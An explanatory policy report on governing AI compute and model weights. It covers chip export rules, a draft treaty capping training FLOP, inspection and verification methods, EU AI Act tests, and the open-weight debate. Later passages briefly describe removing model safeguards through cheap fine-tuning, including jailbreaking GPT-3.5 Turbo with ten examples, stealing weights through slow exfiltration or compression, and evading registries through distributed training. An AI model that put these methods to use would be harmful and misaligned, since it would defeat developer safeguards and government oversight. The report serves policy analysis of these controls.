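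On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* sets out its terms. The rule combines a limit on computing capacity with a test of whether the company behind that capacity, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in a country of concern. Those countries are Macau and any under an American arms embargo, including China. Suppliers need a licence for covered chips when they know that the data centre will provide restricted capacity.

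The capacity limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres. To get a chip's score, officials multiply its speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

So the limit is far below the size of Megaspeed's business. The rule adds up linked sites, so a company can't escape the limit by dividing its work among them, the way the imaginary ink maker could.

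The rule separately requires licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Two identical servers in the same building in Malaysia can therefore fall under different rules depending on who owns them, whereas a system that only counted objects would treat them the same.

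Checking who the user is still differs from judging purpose. A Chinese hospital and a Chinese weapons laboratory are both headquartered in China, and the rule does not require a supplier to tell a harmless training run from a dangerous one. This makes the rule easier to apply than the general-purpose criterion for chemicals, but it will also catch some harmless work and miss dangerous work by users from other countries.

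A company's headquarters can also be hard to establish. Megaspeed's original Chinese owner sold it to a company in the British Virgin Islands, which sold it in November 2023 to a Singaporean shell company. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner. Nvidia maintains that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders, while C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. An inspector could not resolve that disagreement by checking serial numbers. Resolving it would require company registers, loan agreements and bank records from several countries, and under the new rule the supplier is expected to ask for them before the chips leave the factory.

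## A proposed treaty limit on computing clusters

Investigators can count Megaspeed's chips, but governments have not agreed how many missing chips would be dangerous. For plutonium, the IAEA uses a threshold of 8 kg, called a significant quantity (SQ). A draft treaty from November 2025 proposes similar thresholds for computing. It would require governments to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and would ban training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

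The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group whose researchers think that an AI much smarter than people could wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards such systems, perhaps for decades. They concede that the political will for this does not exist. The limits are so low because they are meant to halt progress. A less worried government could use the same method with higher limits.

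### What the draft would limit

The draft has separate limits for the arithmetic in a training run and for the chips that perform it.

| Object | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
| Training run | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
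| Further training of an existing model | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Cluster of chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents, in processing power or memory | Keep in a declared, monitored facility |

The rules for chips closely resemble nuclear material accountancy. Governments would have 120 days to register their clusters, including the location and serial numbers of the chips, and would update the register every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would remain in the register until inspectors certified its destruction. The limit is sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have to register. But it is about 47 times lower than the limit in the American cloud-computing rule of November 2026.

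Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance. They chose a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, and because it leaves some margin for better algorithms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. People could keep using those models under the draft.

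Physicists can calculate how much plutonium a chain reaction needs, but there is no such calculation for superintelligence, so 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is not a known minimum for anything dangerous. A closer precedent, which Scher and colleagues cite, is the American–Soviet treaty of 1974 that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. That limit did not mark a physical threshold, but the negotiators wanted to hold back the development of larger warheads and needed a number that both sides could check.

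The draft also treats quantity as proof of purpose. Unauthorised development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A chemical company can defend a large stock of a toxic chemical by showing a peaceful use for it, but a developer who exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without permission could not offer that defence. Purpose would matter only when someone asked for permission. The treaty's technical body could approve larger runs for self-driving cars, medical technology and other work it considered safe, although the United States and China could each veto its decision.

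### How long sixteen chips would take

The limit on chips makes sense only together with a time. Suppose each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Sixteen chips then manage

16 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second

and to reach the banned amount they need

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about five years.

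Scher and colleagues calculate two years for the same cluster. They assume the chips run at 50% of their maximum speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Someone trying to break the treaty would probably tune the system well, so two years is the safer figure for an inspector to plan with.

A larger run needs far more hardware. To perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days at 40% use, a developer needs

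10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 29,000 chips.

At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 20 megawatts. The same cluster could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a single day.

A training run doesn't use up chips the way a bomb uses up plutonium. A state that puts 8 kg of plutonium into a bomb needs another 8 kg for the next one, but the owner of a cluster can start a second run on the same chips as soon as the first is finished. An inspector therefore needs to know how many chips there are and how long they have been running unwatched.

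The limit on further training looks weaker by this arithmetic. Sixteen chips would reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about six months, or in 73 days on the assumptions Scher and colleagues use. Someone could therefore download an open-weight model and train it past the legal limit on a cluster too small to require registration, and the chip register would not help anyone discover the violation.

### Looking for undeclared clusters

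Under the draft, inspectors would also search for clusters that owners or governments have not declared, beginning with the largest. The training times in the table assume 40% use, and the deadlines and methods come from the draft.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Deadline for registering it | Some useful ways for a government to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, sales records |
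| 10,000 | 3 days | Day 1 | Satellite images, sales records |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | 290 days | Day 100 | Interviews, inspections, undercover purchases |
| 16 | 5 years | Year 2 | Payments to owners, undercover purchases |

Except for the very largest clusters, each deadline falls before the cluster could finish a banned run. The IAEA's timeliness goals are based on the same idea.

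The largest sites are easy to find. A cluster of 100,000 chips uses at least 70 megawatts, gives off a lot of heat and needs heavy power lines that show up in satellite pictures. Some factories use as much electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit aluminium smelters to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. They think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric kettles.

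Police and regulators would have to rely on records and people to find small clusters. They could search the sales records of chip makers and server companies, interview the technicians who build data centres, and pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Governments could also pay owners to hand over their hardware, including broken chips that somebody might repair.

These methods work for a government looking for clusters inside its own borders, but they are much less useful to outsiders if the government is hiding one. Inspectors face the same problem of completeness in Iran. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and allows challenge inspections at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year in each country. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection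 of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which Scher and colleagues used as their model, an accused government has no such veto.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to rely on their own intelligence services as well, and the draft treaty would give both countries everything the technical body learned. That might be enough for the two of them, but other countries would have no independent way to check either one.

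### What the declared chips are doing

Someone diverting plutonium has to take it out of the plant, but the owner of a registered cluster can break the limit on training without moving any chips. Inspectors therefore also have to check what the chips are doing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works much like a material balance. The owner declares what the chips have been working on. Inspectors rerun samples of that work on a computer they trust and check whether the results match. They then add up all the declared work and compare it with the total work the chips did, estimated from power meters and other sensors. Any remainder is the equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF).

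The remainder could be large even if the error was small. At 40% use, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a year. If inspectors could measure this to within 1%, the uncertainty would be

0.01 × 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> = 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

or 13 times the banned amount. A thousand of the chips could spend the whole year on a secret run without making the books look wrong. Large reprocessing plants have the same problem with plutonium. The 1% for chips is only an illustration. Nobody has established the real error, because much of the equipment doesn't exist yet.

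The draft therefore also provides for cameras and other measures at data centres. One measure is to use slow cables between the chips. Chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so chips with slow connections can still run a model for customers but are of little use for ordinary training. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

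Technology that could replace on-site inspectors is still years away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 possible mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. Inspectors could visit sites and monitor power use today. Software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but researchers have not systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work. A reliable FLOP counter inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari argues that it could be enough for tampering with such a device to leave evidence, as with an IAEA seal, even if the device could be defeated.

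### When algorithms improve

A given mass of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb maker in 2050 as it is now. A given amount of computing becomes more useful as researchers find better ways to train models. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year. After two years, the result that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take a ninth as much:

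10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 9 ÷ (6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 1.7 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 200 days on sixteen chips.

The answer depends heavily on the rate of improvement.

| Yearly improvement | Starting now | Starting after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 3 times | 5 years | 1.7 years | 200 days | 67 days |
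| 6 times | 5 years | 300 days | 50 days | 8 days |

The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times, so after two years the sixteen chips might need anywhere from about 65 to 550 days. Sixfold progress lies slightly outside the interval, so it is better treated as a warning than as a forecast.

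An average can also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would immediately shorten the five years to about eight months, and inspectors might not hear of it until somebody had used it.

If progress continued at threefold a year, governments would have to lower the chip limit from 16 to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to preserve the original protection. Scher and colleagues recognise that this would eventually mean monitoring ordinary consumer computers, which may be impossible and which they consider wrong in any case. They therefore propose to ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into more efficient AI chips. The chip limit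 would then depend on a research ban, which inspectors can't check by counting.

A ban on research could be useful even if it worked imperfectly. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes after correspondence with Scher and colleagues that training methods would still improve by 50% a year under the treaty. After two years of progress at that rate, sixteen chips would still need more than two years to complete the training (first row of the table). Without any such ban, the technology for inspecting chips might arrive too late. Ansari's estimates imply that an on-chip counter would take about six years to become widespread. If the computing needed fell threefold each year, it would by then have fallen by a factor of 729.

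### Training across many small sites

Unlike the ink maker, the owner of a cluster could not lawfully avoid registration by dividing the work among small sites, because the draft defines a cluster to include chips "networked to perform workloads together", even in different cities. But inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were working together.

Until recently, treaty drafters could count on slow internet connections to keep developers from splitting training across distant sites. In ordinary training, the chips share their adjustments to the model after every step, which requires connections thousands of times faster than a household's. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes. The sites exchange much less data, but the resulting model is somewhat worse because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

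Rahman, who works at the institute that produced the draft, modelled a well-funded developer that has about two years and uses only unregistered sites and ordinary internet connections. Rahman estimates that the developer would need hardware costing $1.6 million to pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, $31 million to pass 10<sup>25</sup> (the threshold in the European Union's AI law), and $3.8 billion to pass 10<sup>26</sup>.

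The $1.6 million result is less damaging than it sounds. By the draft's own figures, a single cluster at the legal limit would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two years, so very little cooperation between sites is necessary. The larger runs are more revealing because they show how wasteful the method becomes. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is ten times as large as one of 10<sup>25</sup> but costs more than 120 times as much. The resulting model would be only about as good as one trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a single, well-planned data centre.

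These results come from a simulation. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is about half the lowest threshold and about 1/200 of 10<sup>26</sup>. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model and extrapolated them to up to 250 times as many. He considers the general finding robust but the exact values very uncertain above 10<sup>26</sup>. He also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, which would be hard to collect for the largest runs.

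Rahman also assessed what governments could do about it.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower internet connections | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory in unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
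| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

He recommends the last four. A registry is particularly useful because a scattered run wastes computing power, so it needs more chips and leaves more of them unaccounted for. A scattered run also needs more people to install and maintain the equipment, any of whom might reveal it. Investigators can also trace the payments, as they do when someone splits a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report.

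The memory limit is meant to cover clusters of slower chips with a lot of memory, which can stay below a speed limit and still hold a large model. Rahman proposed covering any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, and the draft's definition now does so. He estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden 10<sup>25</sup> run by about half.

None of the measures scores better than "medium" against a state. Together they could still deter a government that feared exposure, but they would give its rivals far less confidence than weighing a can of plutonium does.

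### Nuclear model or chemical model?

Baker argued in 2023 for verifying AI hardware much as nuclear material is verified, and his later work with Kulp and colleagues is more specific about which clusters inspectors could cover. They examine how states could oversee thousands of chips running for several months, and conclude that confident verification is possible if researchers solve a long list of technical problems. Their conclusion supports a limit on runs like the one with 29,000 chips, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could enforce a limit of 16 chips.

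The treaty might not cover even the larger runs for long. With threefold progress each year, a result that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,200 in two years and 1,100 in three. Supporters of the nuclear model can reply that a few years of reliable control would still be valuable, especially if governments used the time to agree on something better.

Some critics think the comparison fails for a more basic reason, which is that the value of AI rises continuously with computing. A state with half the plutonium needed for a bomb has no bomb, but a developer with half the computing can still train a somewhat weaker model and use or sell it. There is therefore no natural place for a limit, and every government gives up something by accepting one. Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using better algorithms, letting the finished model compute for longer on each question,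 or training a small model to imitate a large one. Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail" because the link between computing and risk keeps changing.

Governments often draw lines on continuous scales. No chemical plant becomes dangerous at exactly 200 tonnes, but that threshold still determines which plants the OPCW may visit. A computing limit could work the same way if officials revised it regularly. A more serious objection than arbitrariness is that developers could substitute better algorithms for chips, which a count of chips would not detect. Scher and colleagues effectively accept this when they propose to restrict research as well.

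Mueller, another critic in Ansari's review, goes further and argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governments would have to control all of it, which he considers unrealistic. Rahman's simulation gives his argument some support at the lowest threshold but counts against it at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, where a developer would have to spend billions of dollars and keep thousands of sites secret.

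Another lesson from the IAEA is to evaluate a country as a whole instead of relying on one count. Baker and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Their six layers of verification are security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A cheat would have to get past all of them. If three layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, and they were independent of one another, together they would have an 88% chance.

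They might not be independent, though, because a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three methods that rely on people are, and note that other countries would find it hard to check one state's secret intelligence. But governments could start using these three methods soonest.

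Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, of Uppsala University in Sweden, prefer the OPCW as a model. Their paper, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examines 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international body in 47% of cases. This suggests that mutual inspection becomes impractical with many parties, though it doesn't show that international inspectors do a better job. Using American and Chinese inspectors, as Scher and colleagues' draft proposes, would be unusual for a treaty meant to cover the whole world.

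The OPCW is attractive mainly because it has long experience of inspecting private companies. An AI inspectorate would also have to enter commercial sites, protect trade secrets and deal with equipment that is nearly always in lawful use. The Uppsala researchers would model day-to-day monitoring on the network of sensors that detects nuclear tests. Their inspectorate would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and visit a site when something looked wrong. An unusual reading could trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. This would avoid both the veto in the American draft and the reluctance to accuse that has left the OPCW's power of challenge inspection unused.

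The Uppsala researchers also note several limits to the comparison. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so the inspection rules would need constant revision. An international inspector earns between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn at least $500,000. Inspectors would also have to judge whether a capability was dangerous rather than whether a substance was present. The researchers illustrate this by contrasting a cluster of chips with sarin, which has no civilian use. This example exaggerates the difference, since most of the OPCW's industrial inspections concern chemicals with ordinary uses. But OPCW inspectors work from schedules of chemicals and declared quantities, and an AI inspectorate would need some equivalent.

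Scher and colleagues suggest the opposite of the chemical schedules, which list controlled chemicals and can miss a new nerve agent. Their technical body would keep a list of permitted training techniques, and any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only those. A new technique, even a harmless one, would be off limits for these runs until the technical body approved it.

If inspections were automatic, false alarms would trigger them too. If the monitoring network checked 1,000 data centres once a month and wrongly flagged 1% of the readings, it would order 120 unnecessary inspections a year. Ansari found no published study that measures how often power readings lead to a false report of AI training, so nobody yet knows whether the true rate would be higher than 1%.

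## Export and safety rules for trained models

Limits on computing clusters are meant to keep people from training dangerous models, but governments also have to decide what to do about the weights once a model has been trained. Two laws control the trained model itself. In January 2025 the United States required export licences for the weights of some closed models, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights. The European Union's AI Act regulates models by the amount of computing used to train them and by what people use them for.

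An imaginary model from California shows how both laws work. It has 500 billion weights, and its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens, the short pieces into which developers cut text. In a simple design, training takes about six operations for each weight and token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment:

6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

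At two bytes per weight, the file takes up one terabyte.

Nobody can read the FLOP total from the file. If the developer had stopped after 10 trillion tokens, the training would have taken 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the file would be the same size. Inspectors therefore need the developer's records to find out whether a model crosses a training threshold.

### The American licence for weights

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, sets out the American rule. The rule covered chips as well as models. For closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or more, it required a licence to send the weights to any country, with exceptions for trusted recipients. The Californian model is just above that threshold.

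Officials used training compute as a stand-in for ability because models trained with more of it generally perform better. They promised to consider other measures if better ones appeared. They set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the frontier in early 2025, because weaker models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign suppliers, so requiring a licence for them would have achieved little. The government's experts expected the next generation to make it much easier to build weapons or mount cyberattacks, but the threshold did not correspond to a known point of danger.

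Much depended on where the recipient had its headquarters. A German company could have kept the weights in its own data centre in Brazil without a licence, if the site met strict security conditions. A Brazilian company wanting to keep them there would have needed a licence, and officials would have started from a presumption of refusal, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Companies from 18 allied countries would have had the same privileges as the German company. Firms from China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo would also have faced a presumption of refusal.

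Under the rule, the United States also claimed authority over closed models that foreign developers trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Gibson Dunn called this part "breathtaking" in scope and doubted that all foreign developers would learn of the claim or accept it.

The bureau was so strict because a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once could keep the model's full abilities permanently and pass copies to others.

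### Free to publish

The Californian developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish the same file for anyone to download. The bureau gave several reasons for exempting published weights. It does not generally require licences for published technology. No open-weight model was then known to have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the best ones were weaker than the best closed models. Publication also let independent researchers study a model's safety, and small companies had built some of the best translation tools on open weights. Officials concluded that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

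Another exemption covered closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, however much computing was used to train them. People have little reason to steal a model when they can download a better one. The exemption meant that the effective threshold would rise whenever someone published the weights of a stronger model, and that the rule protected only the lead that closed models had over open ones.

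The exemptions make sense for preventing theft and quiet transfers to hostile governments, but they are harder to defend if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists, who can download a published file as easily as anyone else. The rule let developers decide whether to publish their models. Most developers of closed models don't want to give away their main product, but a company that is losing customers and wants attention could lose that commercial reason to keep its model closed.

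### What is left since the withdrawal

The rule was never tested in practice. Shortly before companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would stifle innovation and offend the many countries with second-tier status. Officials were told not to enforce it, and the bureau promised a replacement, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, an account by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct.

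No new licensing rule specifically for weights appears to have followed by late 2026. The November 2026 rule covers chips and the data centres that use them, but not weights. General export law still covers unpublished weights. An American company would normally need a licence to send them to a firm on the Entity List, such as Megaspeed, or to someone it knew would use them to develop weapons of mass destruction. These older controls depend on the recipient's identity and intentions, not on the number of FLOP.

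### One model, three European tests

The AI Act combines a quantity test, a list and a set of banned uses. The quantity test is in Article 51, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Californian model took twelve times that amount. If its developer offers it in Europe, the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft.

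*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that the presumption is rebuttable, so the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the same category because of what it can do. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. The Act excuses developers of open-source models from some paperwork, but not if their models pose systemic risk. In its treatment of open models, the Act is almost the reverse of the American rule.

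Suppose a Danish company uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Annex III lists recruitment, along with uses like marking exams, scoring people for credit and assessing asylum claims, so the tool is "high-risk". Its maker must manage the risks, check the quality of any training data, keep records and design the tool so that people can oversee it. None of these duties would apply if the company used the same model to plan the canteen menu.

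The company then connects the model to cameras and uses it to infer from employees' faces whether they are bored or angry. Article 5 bans this in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. The weights are the same in all these cases, so an official who examined only the file could not tell which rules applied.

The three parts of the Act apply from different dates. A law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems and added new bans, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

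| Part of the Act | What brings a model or system under it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, original bans | A banned use, such as reading employees' emotions | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5, new bans | Generating child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 51 and related duties | Training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for those already on the market |
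| Annex III | A listed use, such as ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Use in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties will not apply to the Danish company's recruitment tool for another year.

Article 5 resembles the general-purpose criterion for chemical weapons but reverses the default, since the AI Act permits every use it doesn't ban or restrict. Article 5 is a list of uses, so it can become outdated. Legislators had to add the ban on intimate images after people had begun making them with AI, much as governments added the Novichok agents to Schedule 1 after the Salisbury attack.

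Officials also don't always have to prove intent. The ban on manipulative AI covers systems that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, even if nobody intended this. This makes the bans easier to enforce than a pure test of purpose. For example, an inspector can see a camera pointed at a desk and ask what the software does with the pictures.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, criticises the Act for relying on the scale of training. Under the Commission's guidelines, only someone who modifies a model significantly takes on a developer's duties, but a person can remove a model's safeguards with a trivial amount of computing, far too little to count as significant. The criticism is fair of the rules on models, but not of Annex III or Article 5, which cover a small altered model as much as a large one if someone puts it to a listed or banned use.

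### Why the books always balance

The American rule and the European duty to protect weights share a difficulty that nuclear inspectors don't have, because a thief can copy weights without removing them. Suppose the Californian developer registers three copies of its weights, two at home and one in Ireland. Inspectors find all three, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. If a thief then copies the Irish file, inspectors will still find all three registered copies, and the MUF will still be zero.

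Seals and serial numbers can't keep track of copies of a trained model. A developer can calculate a digital fingerprint from the model's file, and inspectors can use it to confirm that another file is identical. But they would have to find the other file first, and if a thief had changed a single weight, the fingerprints would no longer match. Inspectors also can't confirm that an owner has destroyed every copy, because the owner can delete the one inspectors know about and keep another.

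Control therefore has to work before the first copy gets out. One method is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A terabyte is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Over an ordinary data-centre connection of 1 gigabit a second, it leaves in

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

If the developer limits the connection to 1 megabit a second, the same transfer takes

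8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>6</sup> = 8 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 93 days.

A thief could finish the first transfer during a night shift, but the second would take three months, so security staff would have a much better chance of noticing and stopping it.

The withdrawn American rule used the same idea. The text that AGORA reproduces required data centres to cap the output rate of every connection through which someone could reach the weights. If a connection was fast enough to transmit the weights in six months or less, it could offer only narrow functions, such as answering questions, and engineers had to secure it against theft. Sending a one-terabyte file in six months takes about half a megabit a second, so even the 93-day connection would have needed these precautions.

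A popular model has to send out a lot of data to serve its customers. If 10,000 customers each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the answers amount to 16 megabits a second. At that rate, a terabyte would go out in less than six days. The developer can't cut the rate without cutting off customers, so it has to make sure that the traffic contains only answers, with no pieces of the weights hidden in it.

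A thief can also shrink the file. Storing each weight in a quarter as many bits usually makes a model work somewhat less well, but it cuts the transfer time at 1 megabit a second from 93 days to 23. An employee could instead carry the weights out on a drive, which is why the rule also required guards, dedicated storage devices and checks on staff.

These measures delay the spread of the weights only until the first leak. The thief's connection has no speed limit, and a second person can download the stolen file in 2.2 hours. The recipient still needs chips, but not many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen can hold the full terabyte and four can hold the smaller version. Both numbers are below the 16 chips that the draft treaty would leave unregistered, so a government that has lost control of the weights would probably not regain it by monitoring large clusters.

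### Learning from the answers

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights by using distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make versions that are cheaper to run, but a competitor can distill another company's model through an ordinary customer account.

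Suppose the rival collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. That is a billion tokens, or about 4 gigabytes of text, which would pass through the slow connection in nine hours. If the rival trains an existing open-weight model with 50 billion weights on this text once, it needs

6 × (5 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>9</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP,

which is 400,000 times less than the training of the Californian model. Sixteen H100s at 40% use could do it in about 13 hours.

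The rival's model would differ from the original because it would learn most about the kinds of question in the collection, and its performance on other questions would depend on the open-weight model it started from. Distillation is therefore much less serious than theft of the weights, but much harder to prevent. The American rule placed no new restriction on access to models over the internet, because officials wanted foreign customers to benefit from a model without having its weights. But it required data centres to secure these connections against attempts to extract the model. Developers can look for accounts that send a suspicious number of questions, but a patient rival can spread the questions over many accounts.

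### How far behind open models are

The damage from a leak depends partly on how soon people could have downloaded an equally good model anyway. If the best open-weight model will match the Californian model in six months, a thief gains six months, but the loss is far more serious if no open model will match it for three years.

In late September 2026, open models were clearly behind closed ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many test results into one index, scored the leading closed model at 58 in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 on the same index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other Chinese models at 45 and 44.

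A gap of about 12 points can't be converted directly into months, because scores don't rise at a steady rate. A single index also can't show the size of the gap in a particular dangerous skill, such as designing a pathogen. The withdrawn rule compared models on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". If officials had used this index, a closed model that scored below about 46 would now need no licence, however much computing its developer had used. Chinese companies would therefore determine the reach of the American controls through their choice of which models to publish.

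Open models are also spreading beyond the organisations that own large clusters. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025. In February 2026 the developers of the Qwen3.5 family published small models with instructions for running compressed versions on users' own computers.

### Whether to publish

The main argument for restricting model weights is that nobody can recall them once they are published. A company that serves its model over the internet can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model, but it can do none of these things for copies that other people hold. Users can also remove the safeguards against harmful behaviour, and Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to do so.

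Supporters of open release reply that people can remove the safeguards from closed models too. Qi and colleagues (2024), whom Gomes also cites, broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples for less than $0.20, using the company's own service for adapting its models. An article in Tech Policy Press accepts this point but argues that it is no reason to leave safeguards out. The two cases also differ, because OpenAI could inspect the ten examples and cancel the customer's access, while a developer that has published its weights doesn't know when someone is altering them.

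Open release has benefits that some people can't get in any other way. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, pointed out in 2024 that users of open weights don't have to share their data with another company. A hospital could run the model on its own computers and keep its patients' records there. Gomes, who stresses the position of poorer countries, cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud-computing regions and only 30 of those offered the graphics chips that AI needs. For most of the others, adapting a published model is the only realistic way to have one of their own.

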